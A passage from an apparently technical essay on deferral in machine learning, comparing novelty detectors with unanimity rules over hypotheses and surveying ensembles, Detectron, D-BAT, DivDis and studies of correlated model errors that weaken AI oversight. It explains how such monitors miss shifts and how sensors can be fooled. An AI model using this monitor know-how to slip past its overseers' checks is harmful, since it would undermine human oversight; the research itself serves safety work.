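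Density estimates have a different flaw. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is new are proportional to p(*x* | new) / p(*x* | familiar), and an estimate of familiar density supplies only the denominator. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. The numbers 2 and −2 have equal density under the familiar curve, so a density detector gives them the same score. Yet 2 is about 7 times as likely under the new curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar curve. Detection would improve if the fitted curve were centred far to the left of 0, even though it would then describe the familiar data badly.

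Li and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that measure disagreement between plausible settings of a network. As training data accumulates, the plausible settings converge and their disagreement disappears, even on inputs from new categories. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse.

This is a flaw in a novelty detector, but the unanimity rule is supposed to work this way, since more labeled examples leave fewer hypotheses to disagree. The experiment also exposes a risk of the rule, because the network's hypotheses can all agree on a label for a picture of a cat even when none of the labels it can give is correct.

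Li and colleagues also found that improving detection can make a model worse at classifying altered images. One popular method, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images, improved detection on most of their tests with new categories but lowered accuracy on restyled and corrupted images of familiar categories by more than 10%.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts most of this argument but attributes part of the poor performance to faulty benchmarks. In one widely used test, the supposedly new group included a category the network had learned in training. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. But the paper also finds a gap between detectors that have examples of the novelty and those that do not.

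*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag a change in style rather than ignore it, because a change in appearance can make a network unreliable. This is reasonable for a network that mislabels most drawings. But novelty scores detect such changes unevenly. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), three detectors, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, recognized large changes in appearance with AUROCs of 85% to 87%. On data sets closer to the training images, most methods scored only 54% to 59%.

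### Comparing the two triggers

Both sides of this dispute can agree that a useful detector stops the inputs a system would get wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also tested how well detectors separate correctly classified images from both misclassified images and images of new categories. When the familiar images were renditions, maximum softmax probability, which measures the classifier's confidence, achieved an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 58.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 52.7% for nearest-neighbour distance. Maximum softmax probability was the best of the nine scores in all their tests of this kind.

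The results are less clear for systems that act. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two triggers in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing, when the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

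The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin in random places. They compared three kinds of trigger:

- Five triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its preferred action.
- Two novelty triggers used Deep SVDD, one on the raw image and one on the agent's internal features.
- A random trigger asked for help with a fixed probability at every step.

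For the first two kinds, they set thresholds at percentiles of the scores recorded in training. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin for a given frequency of requests.

Every trigger did better than never asking for help. The five uncertainty triggers performed about equally well. The trigger based on novelty in the raw image did barely better, and the one based on novelty in the internal features did clearly better. But asking for help at random beat all the uncertainty triggers and roughly matched the novelty triggers.

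The uncertain agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin. The novelty trigger based on internal features spread its requests over the level, but they were unrelated to the coin's appearance. Like these requests, random ones probably worked well because they brought in the expert early.

To find out what a good trigger would do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers on the test levels themselves, which a real system could not do. The trigger using raw images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one using the agent's internal features requested help more often when the coin was not visible (13.4%) than when it was (6.1%), and mainly near ledges. This is probably because the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. During training, the coin had always been where the agent was going anyway,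 so the agent could earn its reward without learning to recognize it.

This experiment did not test the unanimity rule. "Reach the coin" and "run right" both fit the training levels, but they require different actions once the agent meets a coin in the middle of a level. That situation is disputed, so a learner that kept both hypotheses would ask for help. The agent had learned only "run right", so its confidence measured how sure it was about running right and gave no information about other goals that fitted its training equally well.

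In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues extended the comparison to 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies using 23 methods. At every step, each method selected either the agent or an expert to act. The score was the reward minus a penalty for the expert's time, averaged over a range of penalties.

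The agents had no access to the expert before testing, so the researchers had to choose thresholds without it. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks, let it request help from the normal agent, and selected the threshold that worked best for this pair.

This time, uncertainty triggers based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Still, no method came first in more than three environments, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple uncertainty triggers are often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how its surroundings look.

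Together, the two studies give no general reason to prefer either trigger. Both used Deep SVDD to measure novelty and a single agent's confidence to measure uncertainty, so a better detector, or a trigger based on several hypotheses, could change the ranking. When a method does no better than requesting help at random, there is also little evidence that its score identifies the right moments to ask.

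### The case for novelty detectors

A novelty detector's main advantage is that it can stop an input on which every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the true rule for the four training points is "positive if *x* is between 0 and 5". This rule fits all four points but is not a linear classifier. Every consistent linear classifier labels (10, 0) positive, but the true label is negative, so the unanimity rule gives the wrong answer. A nearest-neighbour detector with any threshold below 9.06 will defer on this point, even if its designer never considered a rule with an upper limit.

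High confidence doesn't show that an input is familiar, because a linear classifier's score keeps growing as a point moves away from the boundary. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, identifies regions that are unknown to a neural network but where its confidence is guaranteed to be high. The proposed measure uses both the network's decision boundaries and the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all of the data.

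The advantage matters most where designers cannot list the possibilities in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, argues this for systems that act in the open world, where nobody can anticipate every event at design time. A hypothesis set is such a list, since it contains only the rules its designer allowed for.

A detector can still miss novelty that its measurements do not capture. The survey distinguishes changes in what a system observes, such as day turning to night, from changes in how its environment works, such as a change in tyre grip. A detector that examines camera images may stop a car at nightfall, even though the right way to drive is much the same, but miss a loss of grip on a road that looks normal. For the second kind of change, the survey proposes a monitor that checks whether the system's observed behaviour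 is consistent with what it learned.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how burdensome a deferral is and how likely it is that the true rule is missing from the hypothesis set. A photo-sorting program saves little work if it sends a person 83% of the drawings it could have labelled correctly. For a machine that could cause irreversible harm, the same rate may be reasonable if that is what it takes to stop an input that no hypothesis handles correctly.

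## Approximating the test with neural networks

The unanimity test is harder to apply than a novelty detector, which can run on almost any trained network. The test depends on every hypothesis that fits the training data, and a large network can represent so many of these that they disagree on almost every new input. Researchers have therefore approximated the test by checking only some of the hypotheses, and their choice largely determines which inputs the system answers.

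### Why strict unanimity disappears

As Aldo's 96 days showed, a learner that considers every possible rule gets a tied vote on every new input. A neural network of fixed size can't represent every rule, but it comes close enough to cause the same problem. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that deep networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

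Mitchell's textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, defines a learner's *inductive bias* as the smallest set of assumptions from which its answers follow logically, given the training data. The unanimity rule assumes only that the true rule is in the hypothesis set. With a large network, this assumption is easy to satisfy but determines the answer for almost no new inputs. The approximations therefore add another assumption, usually that the true rule resembles the rules that training tends to find. For example, a network that has memorized one photograph as an exception fits the data, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce it.

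### Ensembles from different random starts

The simplest approximation is an *ensemble*. A designer trains the same kind of network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights each time, and the system answers only if all the networks agree on the label. The networks serve as a small sample of the version space.

An ensemble of independently trained networks is a biased sample of the rules that fit the data, because training tends to produce simple rules even from different random starts. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks on a task with three input features, where rules based on different features fitted the data. The networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, so the ensemble contained none of the rules that relied on a single feature.

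Such ensembles can also be confident about inputs unlike those in their training data. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on five categories of small photographs and then tested them on images from a different collection. The ensemble often gave its chosen label a probability above 90%.

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, labelled by whether the tissue contains a tumour. It allows a test under a real change of style, because hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) trained a network on images from three hospitals. Its accuracy was 93% on new images from those hospitals and 81% on images from another one.

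They then checked whether the members of an ensemble disagreed more at the new hospital. With 50 images at a time and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test based on the members' votes detected the change in only 13% of trials. A unanimity rule would therefore have accepted images in the new style about as readily as those in the old one, giving little sign that accuracy had dropped. The networks' probabilities contained more information, and a test based on how spread out they were detected the change in 82% of trials.

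### Measuring the cost of the opposite label

An ensemble waits for a dissenting rule to turn up. A second method looks for one directly, by extending the opposite-label test to data that no rule fits perfectly. In 2011, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, proposed to force the opposite label onto a new input and measure how much worse the fit becomes. They called the result the *disbelief index*:

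D(*x*) = (lowest training error of any rule that gives *x* the opposite label) − (lowest training error of any rule)

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1 to 10, with 1 to 5 labelled "no" and 6 to 10 labelled "yes", and each rule accepts all numbers above some cutoff. A rule with a cutoff of 5.7 fits the data perfectly and labels 8.5 "yes". A rule that labels 8.5 "no" needs a cutoff of at least 8.5, so it mislabels at least three of the ten training numbers (6, 7 and 8), and D(8.5) is 30%. Rules that fit the data perfectly can give 5.5 either label, so D(5.5) is 0.

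The learner answers if the index is above a threshold and defers otherwise. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, proved that this is equivalent to the noise-tolerant unanimity test described earlier, which requires agreement among all rules whose training error is close to the lowest. If the best rule that gives the opposite label has too high a training error to be included, so does every other rule that gives that label. The learner can therefore search for that one rule instead of checking infinitely many.

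The guarantee of matching the best rule in the set then holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for this threshold:

threshold = 4√(2(*d* ln(2e*m*/*d*) + ln(8/δ)) / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension. For lines in the plane and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 33 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 4 points for a million. With 100 examples it exceeds 100 points, so the learner would never answer.

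El-Yaniv and Wiener ranked inputs by their disbelief index and deferred on those with the lowest values. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data is computationally hard, so they approximated it with a support vector machine, a standard method for training linear classifiers. To force a label on a new input, they added the input to the training set with that label and ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. The index varied a lot between training samples, so they computed it on 11 random resamples of the training data and took the median.

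In tests on six medical data sets, with 100 training patients each time, deferring by the disbelief index led to fewer errors than deferring near the dividing line on five sets and tied on the sixth. On the Pima data set, deferring near the line never brought the error rate below 8%, however many cases the learner deferred. With the disbelief index, errors fell steadily to zero as the learner deferred more. But the training and test patients came from the same data sets, so these results don't show how the index treats a new style.

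The method also takes a lot of computation, because it retrains the classifier for every new input. A more basic problem is that if a large network can fit one wrong label without making any new training errors, the disbelief index is zero for almost every new input, so the learner almost always defers.

### Training networks to disagree

Two methods from 2022 look for disagreement on a whole collection of new inputs at once. Both train networks to fit labelled training data while making different predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new setting.

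Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share the same internal features, and each one represents a hypothesis. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- each head's error on the labelled data
- λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair of heads on the new inputs
- λ₂ times the mismatch between how often each head uses each label and how often the designer expects that label

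Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and is zero if the two are independent. Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads independent rather than opposed because a head that reverses every answer of another relies on the same features. The third term stops a head from giving every new input the same label.

A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues tested this on the Waterbirds dataset after removing all the water birds on land and land birds on water from the training set, so that classifying by bird and classifying by background fitted the training data equally well. With 16 extra labels, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary two-network ensemble reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose its better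 member raised this only to 36.0%, because labels can't select a rule that neither network has learned.

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally, and the second minimizes its error on the labelled data plus α times its agreement with the first on the new inputs. With two labels, if the networks give one of them probabilities *p* and *q*, their agreement on an input is

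A = −ln(*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The penalty is 1.71 if both probabilities are 0.9, but 0.20 if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues proved for a simple case that this penalty makes the second network use a different feature from the first. If colour and shape predict the label equally well, the first network uses only colour, and the new inputs mix colours and shapes freely, the second network will use only shape.

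The effect on new styles was mixed. On Camelyon17, the better of D-BAT's two networks was 93.1% accurate at a new hospital, compared with 80.3% for normal training. Its accuracy fell to 88.8% when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. DivDis reached 90.4% in its own test on an unseen hospital. But D-BAT barely helped networks trained on product pictures and clip art recognize objects in ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 51.1% with D-BAT and 50.4% without it.

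These figures are for a selected network or head and cover all test inputs. They show that the search can find a better rule, but they don't measure accuracy on the inputs where the rules agree.

Both methods also train toward a particular amount of disagreement. Two independent heads that use two labels equally often will disagree on half of the new inputs, and D-BAT penalizes agreement on all of them. The need to fit the training data is supposed to limit this disagreement, but it constrains a flexible network only weakly. The share of inputs on which the models disagree may therefore depend more on the training objective than on how many labels the data leave undetermined.

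Benoit and colleagues showed that the choice of unlabelled data can determine whether D-BAT or DivDis finds the true rule. In their example, the inputs are points in a square, and the true rule uses the first coordinate. A false rule based on the second coordinate agrees with the true rule on all the training data, and the first classifier learns the false rule. If the two rules differ on every unlabelled point, D-BAT finds the true rule, while a version of DivDis stops at a diagonal line halfway between the two. If the rules differ on only half of the unlabelled points, DivDis finds the true rule and D-BAT overshoots it.

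With images, moving away from the mixture that worked best for a method lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method lowered it by up to 20 points. Training more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement, so it did not make up for a poor search.

A change of style creates a further problem. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling old inputs from new ones is easier than learning a different feature. Suppose all the labelled pictures are photographs and all the unlabelled ones are drawings. The second network can learn to recognize drawings and reverse the first network's answer on them, much like the earlier rule "dog in photos only". Every drawing then looks disputed, so the search only detects novelty, and it uses a lot of computation to do so.

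### Comparing dissent on old and new inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues dealt with some of this by measuring how much dissent the same search produces on familiar inputs. Their method, Detectron, is a practical version of the Rejectron algorithm described earlier. It examines a batch of new inputs and tests whether the classifier in use is still reliable for inputs of that kind:

1. Start with a copy of the classifier. Train it to keep the correct labels on the training data but to give the new inputs different labels from the original.
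2. Set aside the new inputs on which the copy now disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Use up to five copies.
3. Record the share of new inputs on which any copy disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of familiar inputs that were not used for training. Raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of the familiar batches.

The loss function gives each new input a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the batch size. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts 50/51 as much as getting one training label right, so a copy should not misclassify a training example in order to disagree on new inputs. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than 5%.

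The fourth step makes the method usable with flexible networks. A copy of such a network can learn to disagree with the original even on familiar inputs, so disagreement on new inputs is only weak evidence that they are unfamiliar. Detectron therefore tests whether disagreement is easier to produce on the new inputs than on familiar ones.

The next table shows how often three methods detected a change at a false-alarm rate of 5%. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs that look very similar to the CIFAR-10 training images, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on them.

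| Method | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble votes | 10% | 13% | 74% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 16% | 89% | 4% |
| Detectron | 97% | 96% | 83% |

Given enough images, the distance score detected the change of staining, but it missed the photographs, which resemble the training images even though the classifier classifies them less accurately. The ensemble detected the photographs but missed the change of staining. Detectron detected both.

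On Camelyon17, this means the new style was usually not accepted. The drop in accuracy justified the alarm, but the alarm applies to a whole batch, and the original classifier labelled 81% of the new hospital's images correctly. A system that deferred on the entire batch would send a human many images that the classifier labels correctly.

Ginsberg and colleagues also looked at individual images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. As they added copies and set aside the images on which copies disagreed with the classifier, accuracy on the remaining images rose in both collections. The copies therefore tended to disagree with the classifier on images it got wrong, as the unanimity rule requires. This supports using agreement to select answers, at least for photographs that closely resemble the training data.

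Detectron can fail if its copies train for too long. They eventually disagree on all inputs, familiar or new, so their disagreement no longer distinguishes the batches.

Detectron is meant to ignore harmless shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a network trained on handwritten digits at five rotations between 0 and 80 degrees. It was almost equally accurate at every tested angle from −5 to 85 degrees, including angles it had not been trained on. But all three shifts in their main experiments were harmful, so those experiments do not show that Detectron ignores harmless ones.

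### Newer monitors, and language models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, tested both kinds of change. They point out that Detectron has no guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts and needs the original training data and repeated retraining while in use. Their method, D3M, avoids retraining by learning a probability distribution over the network's last layer. It draws many samples from that distribution, finds the highest rate at which any sample disagrees with the network's usual answers, and compares this with the rates on familiar data.

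In one test, models used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 remained about as accurate on later ones, and D3M raised few false alarms. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups, its accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. On batches of 50 Camelyon17 images, D3M raised an alarm 99% of the time, but its permitted false-alarm rate was 10%, compared with 5% for Detectron.

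The sampled layers mostly agreed because they all received the same features. To get more disagreement, Nguyen and colleagues flattened the predicted probabilities with a temperature setting and drew labels from them at random. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from chance rather than from a rule that fits the training data. If the temperature is too high, D3M flags every harmful change but also flags everything else.

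Other recent work keeps Detectron's basic design. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) adopts it because it needs little tuning and works best with fewer than 100 new inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different loss function for training dissenters, though it is equivalent to Detectron's when there are only two labels.

These monitors work on images and tabular data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) also includes language benchmarks, but it studies systems that defer when a confidence score is low, without searching for rules that disagree. It compares these systems with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. With that ordering, a model that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of inputs without error, or 90% of them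 with about 89% accuracy.

Real systems fall short partly because they rank their answers badly. Recalibration, a common remedy, adjusts confidence scores to match how often the model is right, but if it keeps the scores in the same order, the system accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot found that scores which combine several models or use richer features improve the order more. This is a reason to keep several hypotheses even when they are an imperfect sample. A change in the data causes an additional loss, which Rabanser and Papernot suggest reducing with training methods designed for such changes.

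### Which dissenters should count

Using any of these methods requires choosing how badly a rule can fit the training data, and how complicated it can be, before its disagreement no longer counts. The next table shows the effect of both choices for the ten numbers from the disbelief example. It gives the disbelief index of five new numbers under three hypothesis sets. An interval rule accepts the numbers between two limits.

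| New number | Cutoff rules | Interval rules | Every possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.5 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 8.5 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If a dissenter must fit the training data perfectly, 5.5 is the only disputed number under cutoff rules. Under interval rules, 100 is also disputed, because the rule "between 5.5 and 50" fits all ten training numbers and rejects 100. The number −50 is just as far away, but it is settled under both sets of rules because any interval that accepts it gets at least five training numbers wrong.

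Now suppose a dissenting rule may get up to two of the ten training labels wrong. The number 6.5 becomes disputed for both cutoff rules and interval rules. The number 8.5 is still settled for cutoff rules, because any dissenting cutoff rule gets at least three labels wrong. It is disputed for interval rules, because "between 5.5 and 8.2" gets only two wrong. If every possible rule is allowed, no new number is settled at any tolerance.

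The right tolerance for mistakes depends partly on the quality of the labels. If one label in ten is wrong, requiring a perfect fit would exclude the true rule. But tolerating mistakes when every label is correct admits rules that contradict the data, so the system defers more often than it needs to.

The complexity of the hypotheses involves a similar trade-off. Ginsberg and colleagues drew an example in which the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve, with one group of new points close to the training data and another farther away. All straight lines that fit the training data agree about both groups, so both look settled, even though the true boundary is curved. Quadratic curves that fit the data disagree about the far group only, and cubic curves disagree about both. The quadratic set is the correct choice, but a designer usually doesn't know the shape of the true boundary.

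With neural networks, these choices are often implicit in the training settings. Detectron's dissenters start from the original network's weights, use the same architecture, train only briefly and must remain nearly as accurate on familiar data. With the same training data and new inputs, a longer run or a looser accuracy limit admits more dissenters, while a stricter limit makes more inputs appear settled.

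A designer can also exclude a particular kind of rule that would make the copies disagree with the original network. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend training the copies with the same *data augmentation* (random alterations of the training images) as the original. If the original learned from randomly recoloured pictures that kept their labels, the copies should too. A rule that depends on colour will then fit the altered pictures badly, so the copies are less likely to learn it. This could let the system answer on familiar objects in new colours, provided that colour never matters to the label.

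## How a unanimous answer can be wrong

The unanimity rule never errs if the hypothesis set contains the true rule and every training label is correct, but a designer can rarely verify either condition. Agreement can also mislead when the input leaves out a relevant fact, the correct labels have changed since training, or the models a system consults all make the same mistakes.

### When the true rule is missing

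In a small example from *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Aldo enjoys sunny days and cloudy days but not rainy ones. Each hypothesis is a list of requirements that either demands one kind of sky or allows any, so none of them can express "sunny or cloudy". The learner sees that Aldo enjoyed a sunny day and a cloudy day that were otherwise identical, with warm air, normal humidity, a strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast.

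A list that accepts both days can't have a requirement for the sky, so all 32 such lists also accept a rainy day with the same five other values. The learner therefore answers "yes" for that day and is wrong. On each of the other 93 new days, the list with no requirements predicts "yes" and the narrowest list predicts "no", so the learner defers.

If someone then supplies the correct label, it eliminates all 32 lists and leaves the version space empty. That is a clear warning, but it comes after the mistake. Changing the order of the three days doesn't help.

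| First two labelled days | The 32 surviving lists | Unanimous answer for the third day | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny yes, cloudy yes | allow any sky | rainy: yes | no |
| Sunny yes, rainy no | require a sunny sky | cloudy: no | yes |
| Cloudy yes, rainy no | require a cloudy sky | sunny: no | yes |

The same happens with any hypothesis set. If a label empties the version space, it contradicts every remaining hypothesis, so they had all agreed on the wrong answer.

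A mistake may also go unnoticed, because under the unanimity rule people label only the disputed inputs. A designer can also have a person label a random sample of the inputs on which all the hypotheses agree. If 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

If a learner's hypothesis set lacks the true rule, every hypothesis in the set differs from that rule on some input, so a learner that must always answer is certain to misclassify some inputs. The chapter makes this claim about learners in general, but one that can defer may avoid these errors. For example, if all three days are in its training data, its version space is empty before it has answered anything.

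The obvious remedy is to enlarge the hypothesis set. If a list can also accept two kinds of sky, the number of hypotheses rises from 973 to 1,702 and the rainy day becomes disputed, because "sunny or cloudy" rejects it. But the larger set lowers coverage, from 40 settled days to 24 with the four training days from the original example. The designer also has to guess which kind of rule is missing, since adding every possible rule would leave no new day settled.

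Taylor and colleagues would prefer a learner that notices when none of its hypotheses describes the world well. They mention Szita and Szepesvári's version of the "Knows What It Knows" framework, which tolerates some missing rules. But even with linear hypotheses, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas one label per dimension is enough when the true rule is in the set and the labels are exact.

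An unseen class is a special case of a missing rule. If every hypothesis must answer "dog" or "cat", all of them are wrong about a horse, and comparing their answers can't reveal the error.

### When a training label is wrong

The earlier example with day C showed that one wrong label can eliminate the true rule. Later labels don't always expose the mistake. Suppose again that Aldo enjoys every sunny day, but this time someone records day 2 of the original example as a "no". Days 1 and 2 differ only in humidity, so every list that fits both labels requires normal humidity, which rules out the true rule, "sunny". The learner now rejects all 48 humid days without asking anyone, and it is wrong about the 16 that are sunny.

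Day 4 was sunny and humid, and Aldo enjoyed it. If the learner receives that label, its version space becomes empty, which exposes the problem. But a learner that has seen only the first three days may never discover it, because it asks only about days with normal humidity. On those days, "sunny with normal humidity" gives the same answers as the true rule, so every reply fits the wrong rule and the version space shrinks towards it without becoming empty.

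One remedy is to keep every hypothesis that makes at most one mistake on the training data. If the hypothesis set contains the true rule and at most one label is wrong, the true rule is kept, so any answer on which all the kept hypotheses agree is correct.

This protection requires more data. After three training days, the learner would have to defer on every new day, because two hypotheses that disagree about that day each make just one mistake. A list that accepts only the new day wrongly rejects day 1, and so does the hypothesis that predicts "no" for every day. The learner can answer only when several examples support the same conclusion.

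### When the input leaves out what matters

Two burritos can look identical in a photograph even if one contains poison. Arbital uses this case to argue that a concept of a burrito should not be a rule about images. A hypothesis over images gives identical images the same label, so it must be wrong about one of the burritos. If all the hypotheses label the image "safe to eat", the learner will approve the poisoned burrito.

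Enlarging the hypothesis set doesn't help, because no rule over images can correctly label both a safe burrito and a poisoned one that looks identical. If one in 1,000 burritos with a certain appearance contains poison, the label "safe" is wrong for one in 1,000 of them, however many labelled photographs the learner has.

Identical or nearly identical inputs with different labels are the warning sign, but a training set may contain no such pair. Random checks of settled answers may also miss the problem, because a person who looks at the same photograph can't see the poison. The label has to come from another source, such as a laboratory test.

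Arbital proposes fixing this by defining the concept over the causes of the image, so that the hypotheses apply to the burrito itself, including its ingredients. "Looks like a burrito" and "looks like a burrito and contains no toxin" would then be different rules that disagree about the poisoned burrito.

The learner must still infer the ingredients from what it can observe. To be safe, it should answer only if all the hypotheses give the same label to every burrito that could plausibly have produced the image. With only a photograph, it would have to defer on every burrito, so it needs further evidence, such as a chemical test or a record of where the ingredients came from.

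Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem with several sensors. A system learns to recognize food in a room from a camera, a scale and a button that a person presses when food is there. Together, a printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a person tricked into pressing the button can produce the same readings as a real sandwich. Adding sensors would make the deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt this would work for highly capable systems.

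Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system compare situations by what it would observe after taking various actions. If it moved the camera, a printed picture of a sandwich would turn out to be paper, while a real sandwich would still look like a sandwich. This fails if the sensors receive a simulation that is convincing from every angle. The system might then have to consider how the situation arose, including the moment just before the simulation began. They outline a way to do this but leave the formal details to future work.

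### When the correct labels change

The proof that settled answers are correct allows an adversary to choose the inputs, but it assumes that the true rule stays the same. Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviet army hears about the tank classifier and disguises its tanks as American ones, so a picture that would once have shown an American tank may now show a Soviet one. On a cloudy day, a rule based on the tank's appearance and a rule based on brightness can both answer "American" for a disguised Soviet tank.

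A novelty detector would probably accept the picture too, because the disguise makes the tank resemble those in the training set. Spam filters have the same problem, since spammers adapt their messages to how the filters work.

A new label that contradicts a unanimous answer is a warning sign that the correct labels may have changed, especially if similar inputs used to have the opposite label. Checks before deployment can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet, so someone has to keep labelling a random sample of the inputs on which the hypotheses agree for as long as the system is in use.

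A learner can adapt by discarding old examples, but this lowers coverage. If Aldo's learner discards days 1 and 2 and keeps days 3 and 4, the number of surviving hypotheses rises from 6 to 56 and the number of settled days falls from 40 to 17.

Alternatively, the designer can include the date in the input so that hypotheses can represent a change. But the hypothesis set may then contain rules that reverse their answers tomorrow, as in Filan's Bitcoin example, so the designer must also limit when or how suddenly a rule can change.

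### When trained models share their errors

These problems affect even a learner that can check every hypothesis. A system that uses only a few trained models has an additional problem. As with the ensembles described earlier, training may rarely produce the rule that gives the right answer. The models can then all give the same wrong answer on an input where the hypotheses that fit the data disagree.

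Measuring shared errors takes some care, because two accurate models agree on most inputs simply by being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called *error consistency*:

κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

Two models match on an input if both are right or both are wrong. The expected match is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. For two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If they actually match on 91% of inputs, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of inputs instead of 1%.

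Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs with ten people on three kinds of altered picture: outlines, silhouettes, and objects with the texture of a different object. In all three tests, the classifiers' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. Higher accuracy does not explain this. On silhouettes, for example, the classifiers averaged 54% accuracy and people averaged 75%.

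Consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero on the outlines and the mixed textures, so for pictures in a new style, a person may be a much more independent check on a classifier than a second classifier would be.

Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

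| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features. One Google model and one model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

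Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models that learned nothing from each other could both choose the same one. For a system that relies on agreement, however, why the models share a mistake matters less than the fact that comparing them won't reveal it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined error consistency into a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

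*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### How much ten votes are worth

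Suppose ten models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all ten are right on 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of questions and all ten are wrong on one question in 10 billion. The odds that a unanimous answer is right are therefore about 3.5 billion to 1.

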